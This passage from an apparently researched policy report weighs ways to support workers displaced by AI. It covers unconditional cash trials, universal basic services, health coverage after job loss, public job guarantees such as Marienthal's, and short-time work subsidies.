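The OpenResearch results mostly support them on the first point. After three years and $36,000, recipients had no better jobs, no significant increase in qualifications and no more savings. The evidence of harm is much weaker. Recipients worked modestly less, and the trial did not find that the money damaged their health.

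Jesús Gerena, who runs UpTogether, a charity that gives people cash, argued in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (2024) that many media outlets had treated the trial as proof of negative stereotypes about poor people. Vivalt and colleagues note that recipients chose to use some of the money to buy free time, which suggests that they valued the time more than what they could have earned in the jobs open to them. People who judge a policy only by its effect on employment will count that free time as a loss.

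Wage subsidies have a better record on employment than unconditional cash, but the gains are modest. Paycheck Plus, a trial that offered extra tax credits mainly to low-paid workers without children, raised employment in New York by two to three percentage points in its second and third years. In Atlanta the rise was about one point and not statistically significant, and earnings did not rise significantly in either city. Wage subsidies, like wage insurance, do not help people who cannot find a job.

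### What this means for people displaced by AI

The people in these trials had little in common with most workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. In the average randomised American pilot, household income was about $19,000 before the payments, 71% of recipients were women and 74% had children. The cash was a large addition to their income. A payment of $12,000 a year would replace 14% of an office worker's lost $85,000 salary. That worker would still be far poorer and have a strong reason to keep looking for work.

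In the OpenResearch trial, participants who started below the poverty line cut back on work less than better-off participants, and displaced workers might respond similarly to a sudden loss of income. Participants with a bachelor's degree also reduced their work less than those without one. But only about a fifth had a degree, so these comparisons are too imprecise to rely on.

Unconditional cash payments seem to have delayed unemployed people's return to work less than unemployment benefits of similar size would have. This makes sense, since people keep the cash when they take a job.

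The AI Dividend, the first trial aimed at people harmed by AI, is too small to fill the gap in the evidence. It began making payments in late March 2026 and gives nearly 50 people up to $1,000 a month (*Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses*, 2026). What We Will, an advocacy group for tech workers, runs it with the AI Commons Project, which is part of the Fund for Guaranteed Income (Gizmodo, *A program is now sending basic income payments to AI impacted workers*).

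According to technology and labour journalist Brian Merchant, many of the first recipients are low-income tech workers, aspiring software engineers who cannot find a first job, or people who have been out of work for more than a year since being laid off. The organisers also want to help call-centre workers, copywriters, journalists and others affected by AI.

The programme's organisers started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people the full stipend for a year. They hope to distribute $3 million, enough for about 250 people, and are pressing the big AI companies to contribute. BIEN, an international network that promotes basic income, objects to calling the programme a basic income because the programme selects its recipients (BIEN, 2026).

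Payments are due to continue into 2027, and the organisers have yet to publish results. With only 50 recipients and a comparison group of 50, even a well-designed study would have a margin of error on employment of about 20 percentage points either way. Moneywise reports that the programme also combines the money with retraining, so it would be hard to tell which had helped. The programme may be more useful for learning what displaced workers spend the money on and how long they need it.

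The most common worry about unconditional cash is that people will work less. As with longer unemployment benefits, that matters less when jobs are scarce, because other applicants fill the vacancies and the government collects the same tax on their wages. Marinescu argues that if AI causes large and lasting joblessness, policy should put less weight on promoting employment and more on guaranteeing income.

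The worry that cash leads people to leave work is more serious where employers are short of staff. The OpenResearch trial took place during a hiring boom, and employment fell more in Texas, where jobs were growing faster, than in Illinois. Recipients in Texas may have felt safer leaving a job because they expected to find another. The two states also differ in living costs and benefits, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that people would be slower to leave work if AI had made jobs hard to find.

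## Would raising the minimum level of public services work better than cash?

With a cash floor, people buy what they need at market prices. Governments could instead provide more services directly, so that people who lose their wages would still have health care, public transport and perhaps housing. Supporters call this universal basic services (UBS). It works better than cash for health care and care in old age, where a few people face enormous bills. Cash is better for clothes, food and most other everyday spending, and new services would do little for a displaced worker with a mortgage payment due next month.

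### What the guarantee would mean

A group at University College London (UCL) coined the term "universal basic services" in 2017 to invite comparison with universal basic income (UBI). Coote, Kasliwal and Percy (2019) explain in *Universal Basic Services* that "basic" means enough to meet a need, which may be well above the bare minimum. "Universal" means that everyone is entitled to a service when they need it, whether or not they can pay. In Britain, for example, anyone who needs a hip operation is entitled to one.

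A minimum service level is the amount and quality of a service that a government guarantees to everyone. (In Britain the phrase also brings to mind a 2023 law on how much of a service had to keep running during a strike. Parliament repealed it in 2025, and it has no connection with basic services.)

A government can raise the minimum by making a new service free, as Luxembourg did with public transport in 2020. It can also improve a service that is already free, for example by shortening hospital waits, or extend it to more people, for example by giving everyone the free bus pass that older people already have. A free bus pass cuts a displaced worker's household bills at once, but shorter hospital waits do not reduce them.

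A guarantee also needs enough staff and buildings to meet it. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a standard that at least 92% of patients waiting for planned treatment should have waited no more than 18 weeks, but it has not met that standard since 2016.

### The University College London plan

In *Social prosperity for the future*, Portes, Reed and Percy (2017) propose adding housing, food, local transport and information to the services Britain already provides, such as health care and schools. They want to address several pressures on workers, including automation. They chose new services because more spending on free health care would be welcome but would not lower the living costs of the poorest households.

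Housing is the most complicated part. The government would build 1.5 million social homes, more than doubling the 1.2 million that councils then owned, and let them rent-free to people in the greatest need. These tenants would pay no council tax (a local property tax) and would get £1,250 a year for energy and water. Existing council tenants would get the same tax exemption and allowance but keep paying rent. At £189,000 each, the new homes would cost £283.5 billion, and a 30-year loan at 1.8% interest would cost £12.3 billion a year to repay. The tax exemption and allowances would add £4.9 billion, and lower spending on housing benefit would save £4.2 billion.

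The food service would provide seven meals a week to each person in the 2.2 million households that had worried about having enough food in the past year. Everyone would get free bus travel and a basic package covering mobile phone, broadband and a television licence.

| Service | Who would get it | Cost per year | Share of GDP | Average value to the poorest tenth of households, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
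| Housing | Tenants of 1.5 million new homes; smaller gains for existing council tenants | £13.0 billion | 0.7% | £39.48 |
| Food | People in 2.2 million households | £4.0 billion | 0.2% | £24.88 |
| Local buses | Everyone | £5.2 billion | 0.3% | £2.44 |
| Phone, internet and TV licence | Everyone | £19.9 billion | 1.0% | £5.43 |
| Total | | £42.2 billion | 2.2% | £72.23 |

Portes and colleagues give the last total as £83.23, but their four figures add up to £11 less. Local assemblies to run the services would cost another £3 billion a year, bringing the plan's total cost to about 2.3% of GDP. For comparison, Britain spends over 10% of GDP on social security payments, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025).

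The plan's strongest selling point is a comparison with cash, but most of the difference comes from who gets the help. The housing and food would go almost entirely to the poorest fifth of households. The comparison instead shares the same £42.2 billion equally among everyone in Britain, which comes to only £12.47 a week each.

A fairer comparison is with cash given to the same people. The housing and food would cost £17 billion a year and, at the plan's own prices, be worth about £12.5 billion to the people who would get them. Giving the £17 billion as cash to the poorest fifth of households would provide each with about £60 a week, compared with an average of about £44 from the services. This comparison undervalues the homes. The plan counts a free home as saving a social rent of £52 a week, but many new tenants would otherwise have paid a private landlord far more. The public would also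 still own the homes after repaying the loan.

Nearly half the plan's budget would pay for phones, broadband and television, which most households already buy. The plan also uses the retail prices of companies such as BT and TalkTalk, so it assumes no savings from buying in bulk.

The housing costs are out of date. The British government now pays around 5% on 30-year debt, and at that rate the same loan would cost £18.4 billion a year instead of £12.3 billion. Consumer prices have also risen by more than a third since 2017. Allowing for both, the plan would cost very roughly £65 billion a year today. That is still only a little over 2% of GDP, because GDP has grown too.

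Free buses would also cost more than £5.2 billion, because places without a bus service would need new routes to benefit. *The Case for Universal Basic Services* (Gough, 2020) estimates the running cost at 0.26% of GDP and the investment in new buses and routes at another 0.63%.

### Later versions of the idea

Anna Coote and Andrew Percy made the fullest case for UBS in a 2020 book. According to the New Economics Foundation's *The case for universal basic services* (2020), they would build on the NHS and schools and extend the same principle to housing, transport, childcare and care for adults. Their argument has four parts:

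- Services are worth proportionately more to poor people than to rich people.
- Public bodies can provide them cheaply, because they share costs and pay no dividends.
- Sharing services gives people a sense of common interest.
- Public bodies are better placed than private firms to cut carbon emissions.

Supporters of this approach would let charities, cooperatives and private companies provide many of the services, while government raised the money, set standards and made sure everyone had access. Not every service would be free. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The case for a Social Guarantee* allows for subsidies and regulation as well as public provision, and notes that people typically expect to buy their own food.

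More recent British proposals are more ambitious. In *Universal Basic Services*, Jones, Mullally and Siravo (2025) argue for "public luxury", including community dining, free broadband, device repair, and swimming pools and galleries in every neighbourhood. Their summary gives no cost. *Universal Basic Income and Services* (2025), by a little-known group called Just Society, proposes phasing in a basic income and guaranteeing energy, transport, internet access and housing alongside it.

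### What a British renter would gain

Suppose a single 30-year-old in an English city earns £30,000 a year in an office job, or £483 a week after tax, and rents a one-bedroom flat for £180 a week. Her employer replaces her team with software. She claims Universal Credit, whose basic rate for a single person aged 25 or over is £98 a week, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity. She also gets help with rent, up to a local limit. The table uses an assumed limit of £150 a week and plausible round numbers for her other bills.

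| Pounds per week | In work | Out of work now | Out of work, with free buses, phone, internet and TV licence | Out of work, with a free home and seven meals as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 483 | 248 | 248 | 98 |
| Rent | 180 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Council tax | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Energy and water | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Buses | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone, internet, TV licence | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
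| Food | 55 | 55 | 55 | 40 |
| Left over | 148 | −62 | −27 | 58 |

The services that go to everyone would cover a bit more than half of her weekly shortfall. The £12.47 payment, worth about £17 in today's prices, would cover just over a quarter. She gains more from the services because she lives alone and relies on the bus. A couple with a car and one broadband line would save about £18 a week between them, so they would prefer the £34 they would get in cash.

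Only the free home would solve her problem, but she would probably not be offered one. England already has about 1.3 million households on waiting lists for social housing, many of them in overcrowded or temporary accommodation, and a single person who lost her job last month would have to join the queue behind them.

If she did get a home, the council might take it and the meals away once she found another £30,000 job. Working full time would then leave her only £125 a week better off, or a little over £3 an hour. Today, without the new services, the same job would leave her £210 a week better off. Guy Standing, an economist who has campaigned for a basic income for decades, makes this objection to the UCL plan in *Why ‘Universal Basic Services’ is no alternative to Basic Income*. He points out that the housing and food are not universal, so someone would have to test people's need for them.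 Portes and colleagues concede that neither is universal. The council could let her keep the home for good, but then it would not be available to the next person who lost a job.

Services that everyone gets avoid this problem and also reach people whom means-tested benefits miss. The £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit would exclude many laid-off professionals, but they would still have the free bus pass and broadband.

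### Health cover lost with the job

Unlike British workers, many Americans lose their doctor when they lose their job, because they get health insurance through their employer, which usually pays most of the cost. Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labour economist, wants the United States to create a programme for long-term unemployment and considers health insurance the biggest obstacle to it.

A laid-off American can usually stay on their former employer's health plan for up to 18 months under a federal law known as COBRA, but they must pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own, plus a 2% fee. KFF, a health research organisation, found that the average employer plan cost $9,325 for a single person and $26,993 for a family in 2025. Under COBRA, that would be about $790 or $2,290 a month.

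The office worker on $85,000 in the earlier examples would get about $1,190 a month in unemployment benefits in Florida. Health insurance for one person would take two-thirds of that, and family cover would cost nearly twice the benefit. In Massachusetts, where the worker would get about $3,540 a month, family cover would take about 65% of the benefit. Family cover would also cost more than a $15,000 guaranteed income, which pays $1,250 a month.

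Medicaid insures people on low incomes. The 40 states that have expanded it look at the income of most working-age adults and ignore their savings, so Edwards is too pessimistic in writing that laid-off workers would have to use up all their savings to qualify. But unemployment benefits count as income, so the Massachusetts worker would generally be over the limit until the benefits ended.

Florida is one of the ten states that have not expanded Medicaid, and a childless adult there cannot normally get it however poor they are. Federal subsidies for private plans start at the poverty line, so someone with no income for a full year would be too poor for those as well. In other states, a 2025 law will require most adults who qualify through the expansion to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month from January 2027, and looking for a job will not be enough.

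Edwards proposes enrolling people in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits. Adults without disabilities and their children are the cheapest to cover because they use little health care. Some might like Medicaid so much that they delay returning to private insurance, but Edwards thinks this would reflect the price of private insurance more than unemployed people's motives. In 2021, Congress instead paid laid-off workers' full COBRA premiums for six months. That let people keep their doctors, but their care was covered at the prices employers' plans pay.

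For Americans displaced by AI, extending public health coverage looks like the most useful way to raise the minimum level of services. It would remove one of the largest bills a job loss creates. It could also start quickly, since most of the newly enrolled would already have been seeing doctors and the country would not need many more clinics. It would not help workers in Britain or Denmark, who keep their health coverage when they lose their jobs.

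### Where services beat cash

The main advantage of services such as health care and care in old age is that they pool risk. A British government commission estimated in 2011 that about one in ten people aged 65 would face lifetime care costs of more than £100,000, while many would pay little or nothing. If the government gave every pensioner the average cost in cash, most would get more than they needed and some would still lose their homes. Pensioners could not easily use the cash to insure themselves, because British insurers sell almost no long-term care insurance. A service, or public insurance that pays for one, can give each person the care they need.

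Public provision can also be cheaper. Coote and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which the United States, with its largely private system, spent £6,311 a person on health care and Britain spent £2,777. Life expectancy was 78.8 years in the United States and 81.4 in Britain. Guns, road deaths and diet also affect how long people live, so the life expectancy figures are weak evidence about the quality of hospitals, but the gap in spending is large enough to matter. Public provision saves the most where a single large buyer can bargain or where competing networks would waste money. It saves much less on mobile phones, which competing companies already sell cheaply.

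Public services can also add to supply. City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* argues that AI may push the cost of software and administration towards zero, but that extra cash could raise the price of housing and health care, because land, planning rules and professional licensing limit how quickly countries can add them. Building 1.5 million homes would push rents down whether the government let them free or at a modest rent.

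Supporters expect services to be more popular than cash payments. Coote argues in LabourList's *Starmer hasn’t backed universal basic income. Here’s why he is right* (2020) that free services act as a "virtual" income and give people a sense of being in it together. Portes and colleagues note that a Conservative plan to stop giving free school meals to all younger children was very unpopular in the 2017 election. However, Standing points out that British operators and councils cut more than 3,000 bus routes in a decade, including some used mostly by pensioners with free passes. A government can run down a service gradually without announcing its withdrawal, which is harder to do with a monthly payment of a known amount.

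### Do services reduce inequality?

The best-known evidence comes from an OECD study of 27 rich countries, using data from the late 2000s. Gough reports that public services were worth 76% of after-tax income to the poorest fifth of people and 14% to the richest fifth. Health care and education made up most of this value. Counting services as income reduced measured inequality by 20% on average.

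The richest fifth had roughly five and a half times the income of the poorest fifth, so despite the different percentages, the services were worth about the same amount of money to both groups. A flat cash payment of the same size, funded by the same taxes, would have reduced measured inequality by about as much. The study is good evidence for giving everyone the same support, but it doesn't show whether that support should be a service or a payment.

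The figures also treat health spending as if it made people richer, so pensioners look better off partly because people of their age need more treatment. The data are nearly 20 years old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### Where cash beats services

Will Stronge (2020), in *UBS*, compared the proposed services with surveys that asked the British public what everyone needs for a decent life. The 2012 survey's list included bus fares and internet access, which a free service could easily provide. It also included three complete outfits for each member of the household, toys, nightwear and treats for children on special occasions. Earlier lists included warm coats, presents for friends and a hobby. Most of the items, such as clothes and presents, are things that people want to choose for themselves.

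The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) similarly finds that living with dignity requires enough money to make choices and keep up relationships, as well as access to essential services.

People also differ in what they need from the same service. Free buses help a cleaner who lives on a city route but not a carer in a village with no buses. Germany's public long-term care insurance lets people choose between services and a smaller cash payment, and Standing reports that three-quarters took the cash because it let relatives look after them at home. Cash lets people choose the care that suits them, but it may also keep wives and daughters at home doing care work for very little pay.

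Coote and colleagues accept that critics who warn of paternalism and centralised power have a point. They reply that local control and giving users a say would help, and that market choice mainly empowers people who are already well off and well informed. This is a good reply for hospitals, where patients know much less than doctors, but a weak one for groceries.

Supporters of public services often make cash look more expensive than it is. Standing objects that they compare the gross cost of a basic income with the net cost of services. One of their estimates put the gross cost of free childcare in Britain at £33 billion a year, then reduced it to a net £1.7 billion by assuming that more parents would work, pay tax and claim fewer benefits.

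Quebec, which introduced childcare at $5 a day in 1997, offers a test of that assumption. Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan found that employment among mothers in couples rose by nearly 8 percentage points, and that the resulting extra tax revenue covered about 40% of the programme's cost. If Britain recovered the same share, its £33 billion cost would fall to about £20 billion. Pierre Fortin, Luc Godbout and Suzie St-Cerny estimated that Quebec's programme more than paid for itself. Both estimates depend on parents finding jobs, so less of the money would come back if AI made jobs scarce.

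Cash and services are compatible, as several supporters of UBS now say. By 2021, Coote had come to favour combining them. In *Towards a Sustainable Welfare State*, she called them "two sides of the same coin" and added an income guarantee to the plan. Even Standing says he wants better public services, and objects mainly to presenting them as a replacement for cash.

### Homes and carers take years

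Cash can reach people in weeks, as the American pandemic payments did, but the UCL plan allows seven years to build its homes. Meeting that schedule would require more than 200,000 social homes a year, a pace Britain has not reached for at least half a century. According to figures quoted by Portes and colleagues, 2,298 social homes were built between April 2012 and September 2014, while nearly 23,000 were sold.

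Expanding care services depends more on hiring staff than on constructing buildings. When New Mexico made childcare free for families of every income in November 2025, the state estimated that it would need about 5,000 more childcare workers. Quebec's childcare system may have grown too fast. Baker, Gruber and Milligan found that children in the province became more aggressive and had worse health after the expansion, perhaps because the new places were not very good. If AI left many people out of work, recruitment would get easier, and governments could hire some of them as carers. But some displaced workers may not want care jobs or be good at them.

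Services also tend to get more expensive as an economy grows. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s. Suppose a carer makes eight home visits a day. Over 20 years, new machines raise output and pay in other jobs by 50%, but the carer still makes eight visits a day because washing and feeding someone takes as long as before. Carers' pay also has to rise by about 50%, or they will leave for other work, so each visit costs about 50% more.

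If the cost of visits rises faster than prices in general, pensioners who receive a cash sum linked to prices can afford fewer visits each year. If the government guarantees the visits instead, it has to pay the extra or let standards slip. American budget forecasters already assume that Medicare spending per person will grow at least as fast as GDP per person in the long run. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if AI raised productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, the spending that Congress sets annually could still fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056, because nothing obliges Congress to raise it in line with GDP. That budget covers defence as well as transport and education. Public buses and schools could then get steadily worse compared with what people buy privately, even as the country got richer.

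AI might break this pattern by making some services, such as tutoring, legal advice or reading medical scans, much cheaper to provide. It seems less likely to do the same soon for washing a frail person or fixing a boiler.

New public services would not pay off existing loans. The worker who earned $85,000 and owes $2,000 a month on a mortgage would have to lose the house before qualifying for a new social home. Governments can deal with housing debt directly. Ireland's mortgage-to-rent scheme, which dates from 2012, lets a social landlord buy the home of an owner who cannot keep up the payments and rent it back to them. Edwards suggests a federal programme that would buy people's homes so they could move to places with more jobs, which would also steady house prices in the places they left. Longer and higher unemployment benefits would help more owners than either scheme, because most would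 find another job before they lost the house.

Matthew Thompson (2020), in *Universal Basic Income as emergency measure and enduring reform*, suggests using cash as a short-term bridge while governments build up services. That order suits displacement by AI because governments would not need to predict how many jobs will be lost. A government could start with payments and a wider entitlement to health cover, then build homes that would be useful even if AI displaced few people.

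### Places that have raised the minimum

Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, made public transport free for its residents in 2013. Oded Cats, Yusak Susilo and Triin Reimal surveyed households before the change and nearly a year after. Use of public transport had risen by 14%, but many of the extra trips replaced walking. Free travel saves regular passengers money, but it seems to have only a modest effect on how people get around.

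A small American experiment is more relevant to displaced workers. David Phillips gave travel subsidies to randomly chosen clients of an employment agency in Washington, DC. In the first two weeks, they applied and interviewed for 19% more jobs than clients without the subsidy, and the effect was largest for people who lived far from jobs. There was weaker evidence that subsidized clients also found work sooner. The clients were mostly looking for low-wage jobs, so the effect would probably be smaller for office workers who apply online.

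In September 2025 England expanded government-funded childcare to 30 hours a week in term time for children from nine months old, provided that their parents have jobs. A parent who is still out of work after a short grace period loses some or all of those hours, just when she needs time to attend interviews or retrain. The scheme repeats, on a smaller scale, the American mistake of tying health insurance to employment. Continuing the hours for a year after a layoff would cost little, because the child already has a nursery place.

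South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has made the most ambitious promise. Before taking office in June 2025, he campaigned for a "basic society" in which the state would guarantee everyone a minimum in areas such as housing, health care, education and care. His government has started with vouchers, which are closer to cash. In 2026 it began giving residents of several rural counties 150,000 won (about $100) a month in vouchers that they can spend only locally. The two-year trial is meant to slow the decline of shrinking towns, so it will provide better evidence about the effects on local shops than about whether guaranteed services can replace a lost wage.

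## Should governments provide jobs or slow layoffs instead?

Cash and free services can replace much of what a wage buys, but they leave people without work. Governments could instead hire displaced workers or pay private firms to keep their staff. Public jobs at modest pay would be useful whether or not private jobs return. Subsidies to firms suit a short slump but do much less good in a lasting shortage of jobs.

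### What work gives people besides pay

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of work from the effect of pay in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The refugees cannot legally work, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first got a part-time job for two months, walking round their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. The second got the same money for answering a weekly survey, and the third got only a small fee for the survey.

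The job improved a combined measure of mental wellbeing by 0.21 units, while the cash improved it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. At the start, 78% of the refugees were depressed, and the job lowered that rate by about ten percentage points. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of those would have done so even if it meant turning down an easier activity that paid about $2.50, roughly what the average refugee had in savings.

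The refugees who worked felt more valuable to their families, which seems to have mattered more than having company or doing something useful. In the 2021 version of *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, most of the gains went to men. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results elsewhere because the job was easy and brief and the refugees had very little else to do. A laid-off translator with friends and hobbies would probably gain less from such a job.

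In Germany, some of the harm from unemployment seems to come from other people's expectations. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed people in a long-running household survey as they retired. Retirement changes little about the daily life or income of someone who has been out of work for years. Yet the life satisfaction of a typical long-term unemployed man rose by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and by nearly 0.7 if he had still been looking for work, according to the economists' summary for the research site VoxEU. By comparison, getting married adds about 0.2. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before.

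The economists attribute this to society expecting people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. They counted only people who did not intend to go back to work, so the result is weak evidence about a 40-year-old who wants another career. Other studies they review found that unemployed people suffer less where local unemployment is high, presumably because being out of work is less unusual there. If AI made joblessness common, some of the shame might therefore fade, which would weaken the case for providing jobs but probably not eliminate it. Hardly anyone in the refugee camp had a job, so being out of work can't have set people apart, yet working still made them feel better.

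### Hiring people directly

American unemployment was above 14% in every year from 1931 to 1940, and the federal government responded partly by hiring people. The Works Progress Administration, which built roads, schools and parks, employed about 3 million people at its peak, in a labour force of some 50 million. The same share of today's labour force would be about 10 million. Dynan and colleagues also give a figure of 3 million for the Civilian Conservation Corps, which sent young men to plant trees and build trails, but that was its total over nine years. It never had many more than 500,000 at once.

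New Deal work relief probably replaced some private jobs. Todd Neumann, Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor (2010) found in monthly records from American cities that private employment fell and private earnings rose after work relief expanded. Employers at the time complained that relief work made it harder to hire.

The best modern test of a job guarantee took place in Marienthal, a former factory settlement in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl. The sociologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied the effects of unemployment there in the early 1930s, after the settlement's only factory closed. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident of the town who had been out of work for at least nine months, and residents could refuse without losing their benefits.

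Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. The employment service then paid private employers to hire some of them, covering the full cost for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. The rest could join a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and similar work. By the end, 80 of the 112 eligible people had found a job: 45 at the enterprise, 22 with a subsidised employer and 13 with no subsidy. One woman who had worked in a canteen took an office job at a funeral parlour and now also paints its urns, according to INET Oxford's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2023).

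*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluated the scheme by matching participants in pairs and randomly choosing one from each pair to start four months earlier, which gave two groups of 31. Before the second group began work, the first group's income was about €390 a month higher, at €1,280. Its members also felt more financially secure, more active and more respected. Anxiety, depression and physical health did not clearly change.

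Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar unemployed people in nearby towns. Most of the difference came from the subsidised jobs, but participants also spent 198 days in unsubsidised jobs, compared with 169 in the other towns. Public employment schemes elsewhere have generally done little to help people into unsubsidised jobs, so this small gain is better than usual.

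The guaranteed jobs do not seem to have replaced many existing ones. If each had replaced an ordinary job, short-term unemployment in the town would have risen from about 3% to 4.5%, but it did not rise noticeably. The town is too small for the data to rule out some displacement. People who had recently lost a job found work faster than people in the comparison towns, rather than waiting for a guaranteed job.

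The scheme cost €1,092 a month per person, 28% more than the €850 the state spent on similar people elsewhere. INET Oxford had forecast in 2023 that it would cost no more than benefits. That forecast may still be about right once taxes are included, because Kasy and Lehner estimate that around 30% of the scheme's spending came back to the state as tax and social insurance contributions.

Marienthal's participants were very different from most workers exposed to AI. They were about 45 on average and had spent more than four of the previous ten years out of work, and nearly a third had a recorded health condition. Britain's Future Jobs Fund provides evidence on young people who have never had a proper job. It paid for six-month jobs from 2009 to 2011, mostly for people aged 18 to 24. A 2012 government evaluation found that two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more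 likely than similar young people to be in unsubsidised work. Employers were hiring slowly at the time, so this is encouraging evidence for graduates who can't get a first job. The six months gave participants the work record that beginners lack.

### A guarantee at $25 an hour

Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced a resolution in September calling for the federal government to guarantee everyone a job, according to her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reports that the jobs would pay at least $25 an hour and that local bodies would run them. The resolution would not create any jobs by itself. A separate bill from Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman and Senator Cory Booker would fund a pilot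 in places with high unemployment. The pilot would offer a local minimum wage, health insurance and up to eight weeks of paid training, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (2026).

A full-time job at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year, double the hotel cleaner's old wage of $500 a week and about 61% of the office worker's $85,000. Booker says more than 7.5 million Americans are unemployed. Hiring all of them at $25 an hour would cost about $390 billion a year in wages, and insurance, supervision and materials would add much more.

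More people would probably apply than are unemployed. The median American worker earns roughly $25 an hour, so nearly half of those with jobs could get a raise by switching. Private employers would have to match the offer or lose staff. Pressley sees this as an advantage, and argued that an earlier version would force employers to pay a living wage, according to The Root. But some employers would close or automate instead of raising pay, and the government would employ people who already had jobs.

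Marienthal is little reassurance on this point, because its jobs paid about €1,500 a month in a town where the average was €3,308. A guarantee at that sort of wage also grows and shrinks with the economy. People join when they can't find anything better and leave when employers start hiring, so the government does not have to predict whether a job shortage will last. At $25 an hour, many people would have no reason to leave.

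### What would the workers do?

Dynan and colleagues set three tests for public jobs during a lasting job shortage. The government must be able to create many of them without much training or equipment, the work must feel worthwhile, and it must not replace much private work of the same kind. Road building, the classic New Deal job, now fails the first test because it depends on skilled workers and heavy machines. Clerical work for public offices passes the first test, but AI can do much of it, so the government would be paying people to do what software does more cheaply.

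Dynan and colleagues think that caring for children and older people might pass all three. Many families will want care they can't afford, so publicly employed carers could add to private care. Federal rules require only 75 hours of training for home health aides, about two weeks. Dynan and colleagues expect demand for human carers to stay high even as machines do more of the work.

The first difficulty with guaranteed jobs is setting the pay. Home health and personal care aides earned about $17 an hour in 2024. If a guaranteed job helping pensioners paid $25, private agencies would lose their staff to it, and some pensioners would lose the help they already had. Raising pay to $25 for all of the country's roughly four million aides would prevent this, but it would cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

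A job guarantee is also an awkward way to staff a care service. The number of people in guaranteed jobs should fall when private hiring recovers, but frail older people will still need help with washing. Permanent public hiring would give them regular carers, though it would not promise a job to everyone who wants one. According to Capitol Releases, Watson Coleman argues that useful work is already going undone because local governments cannot afford it. If she is right, much of the benefit could come from giving them the money to hire. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, would fund public work with a token tax.

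Anthropic proposes a middle course, in which monthly payments for people without unemployment benefits would be higher for those who took jobs in fields short of staff, such as child care, elder care or teaching. Existing employers would do the hiring, and people could turn the jobs down. The higher payments would not help much if those employers had no money for extra staff.

### Paying firms to keep staff

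A firm with too little work can cut everybody's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff. Germany supports this through *Kurzarbeit* ("short-time work"), which replaces 60% of the take-home pay workers lose, or 67% if they have children, normally for up to a year. Someone who takes home €2,000 a month and drops to half-time gets about €1,000 from the employer and €600 from the state. In 2009 German output fell by more than 5%, but unemployment hardly rose. About 1.4 million people were on short-time work at the peak. Many American states run a similar scheme, usually called work sharing, through unemployment insurance, but few firms use it.

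Short-time work is meant for firms whose customers will come back. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's scheme after the financial crisis and found that it saved many jobs, but that the firms using it tended to be less productive. This matters little in a brief shock, but in a long one the subsidy keeps people at weak firms when stronger firms could have hired them.

When a firm's own software has taken over the work, the lost hours are unlikely to return, so *Kurzarbeit* would only postpone the layoffs. The scheme makes more sense for businesses hurt indirectly, such as a restaurant that loses its lunch customers while nearby offices reorganise.

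Anthropic's proposed tax credit is meant to deal with this by paying firms only if they move staff into substantially different roles. Its cost would depend on which workers a company could claim for. Suppose a company of 400 plans to dismiss 100 people, and a credit of $5,000 per worker persuades it to keep 40 of them. If it can claim for all 340 remaining staff, the government pays $1.7 million, or $42,500 for each job saved. If it can claim only for people it has moved, the bill could be as low as $200,000. But the company could claim for people it would have moved anyway, or give old jobs new titles to qualify.

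Fraud is another risk. During the pandemic, Congress offered employers a retention credit worth up to $26,000 per worker. In September 2023 the Internal Revenue Service temporarily stopped processing new claims because so many were improper.

The credit could also hurt beginners, because a company that is paid to keep its current staff has fewer openings. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments could support junior jobs instead. These jobs are partly training, and firms have reason to offer too few of them because trained people often leave for other employers. If AI does the routine tasks that used to make a junior worth hiring, firms will offer even fewer.

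A government could also make all workers cheaper to employ by abolishing payroll taxes, which Dynan and colleagues estimate would cut the cost by roughly 15%. This would suit a lasting shortage of jobs better than a retention credit would, because it would apply to new hires as well as existing staff. But payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, and Americans regard those benefits as earned partly because they have paid in.

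### The case for slowing down

Suppose a company can replace 100 people with AI, and local employers have only 25 suitable vacancies a year. If the company dismisses everyone at once, 25 people find work immediately, 25 wait a year, 25 wait two years and 25 wait three, for a total of 150 years of joblessness. If it dismisses 25 people a year instead, everyone finds work immediately. The company saves money more slowly, but the people it keeps would otherwise have been unemployed and producing nothing.

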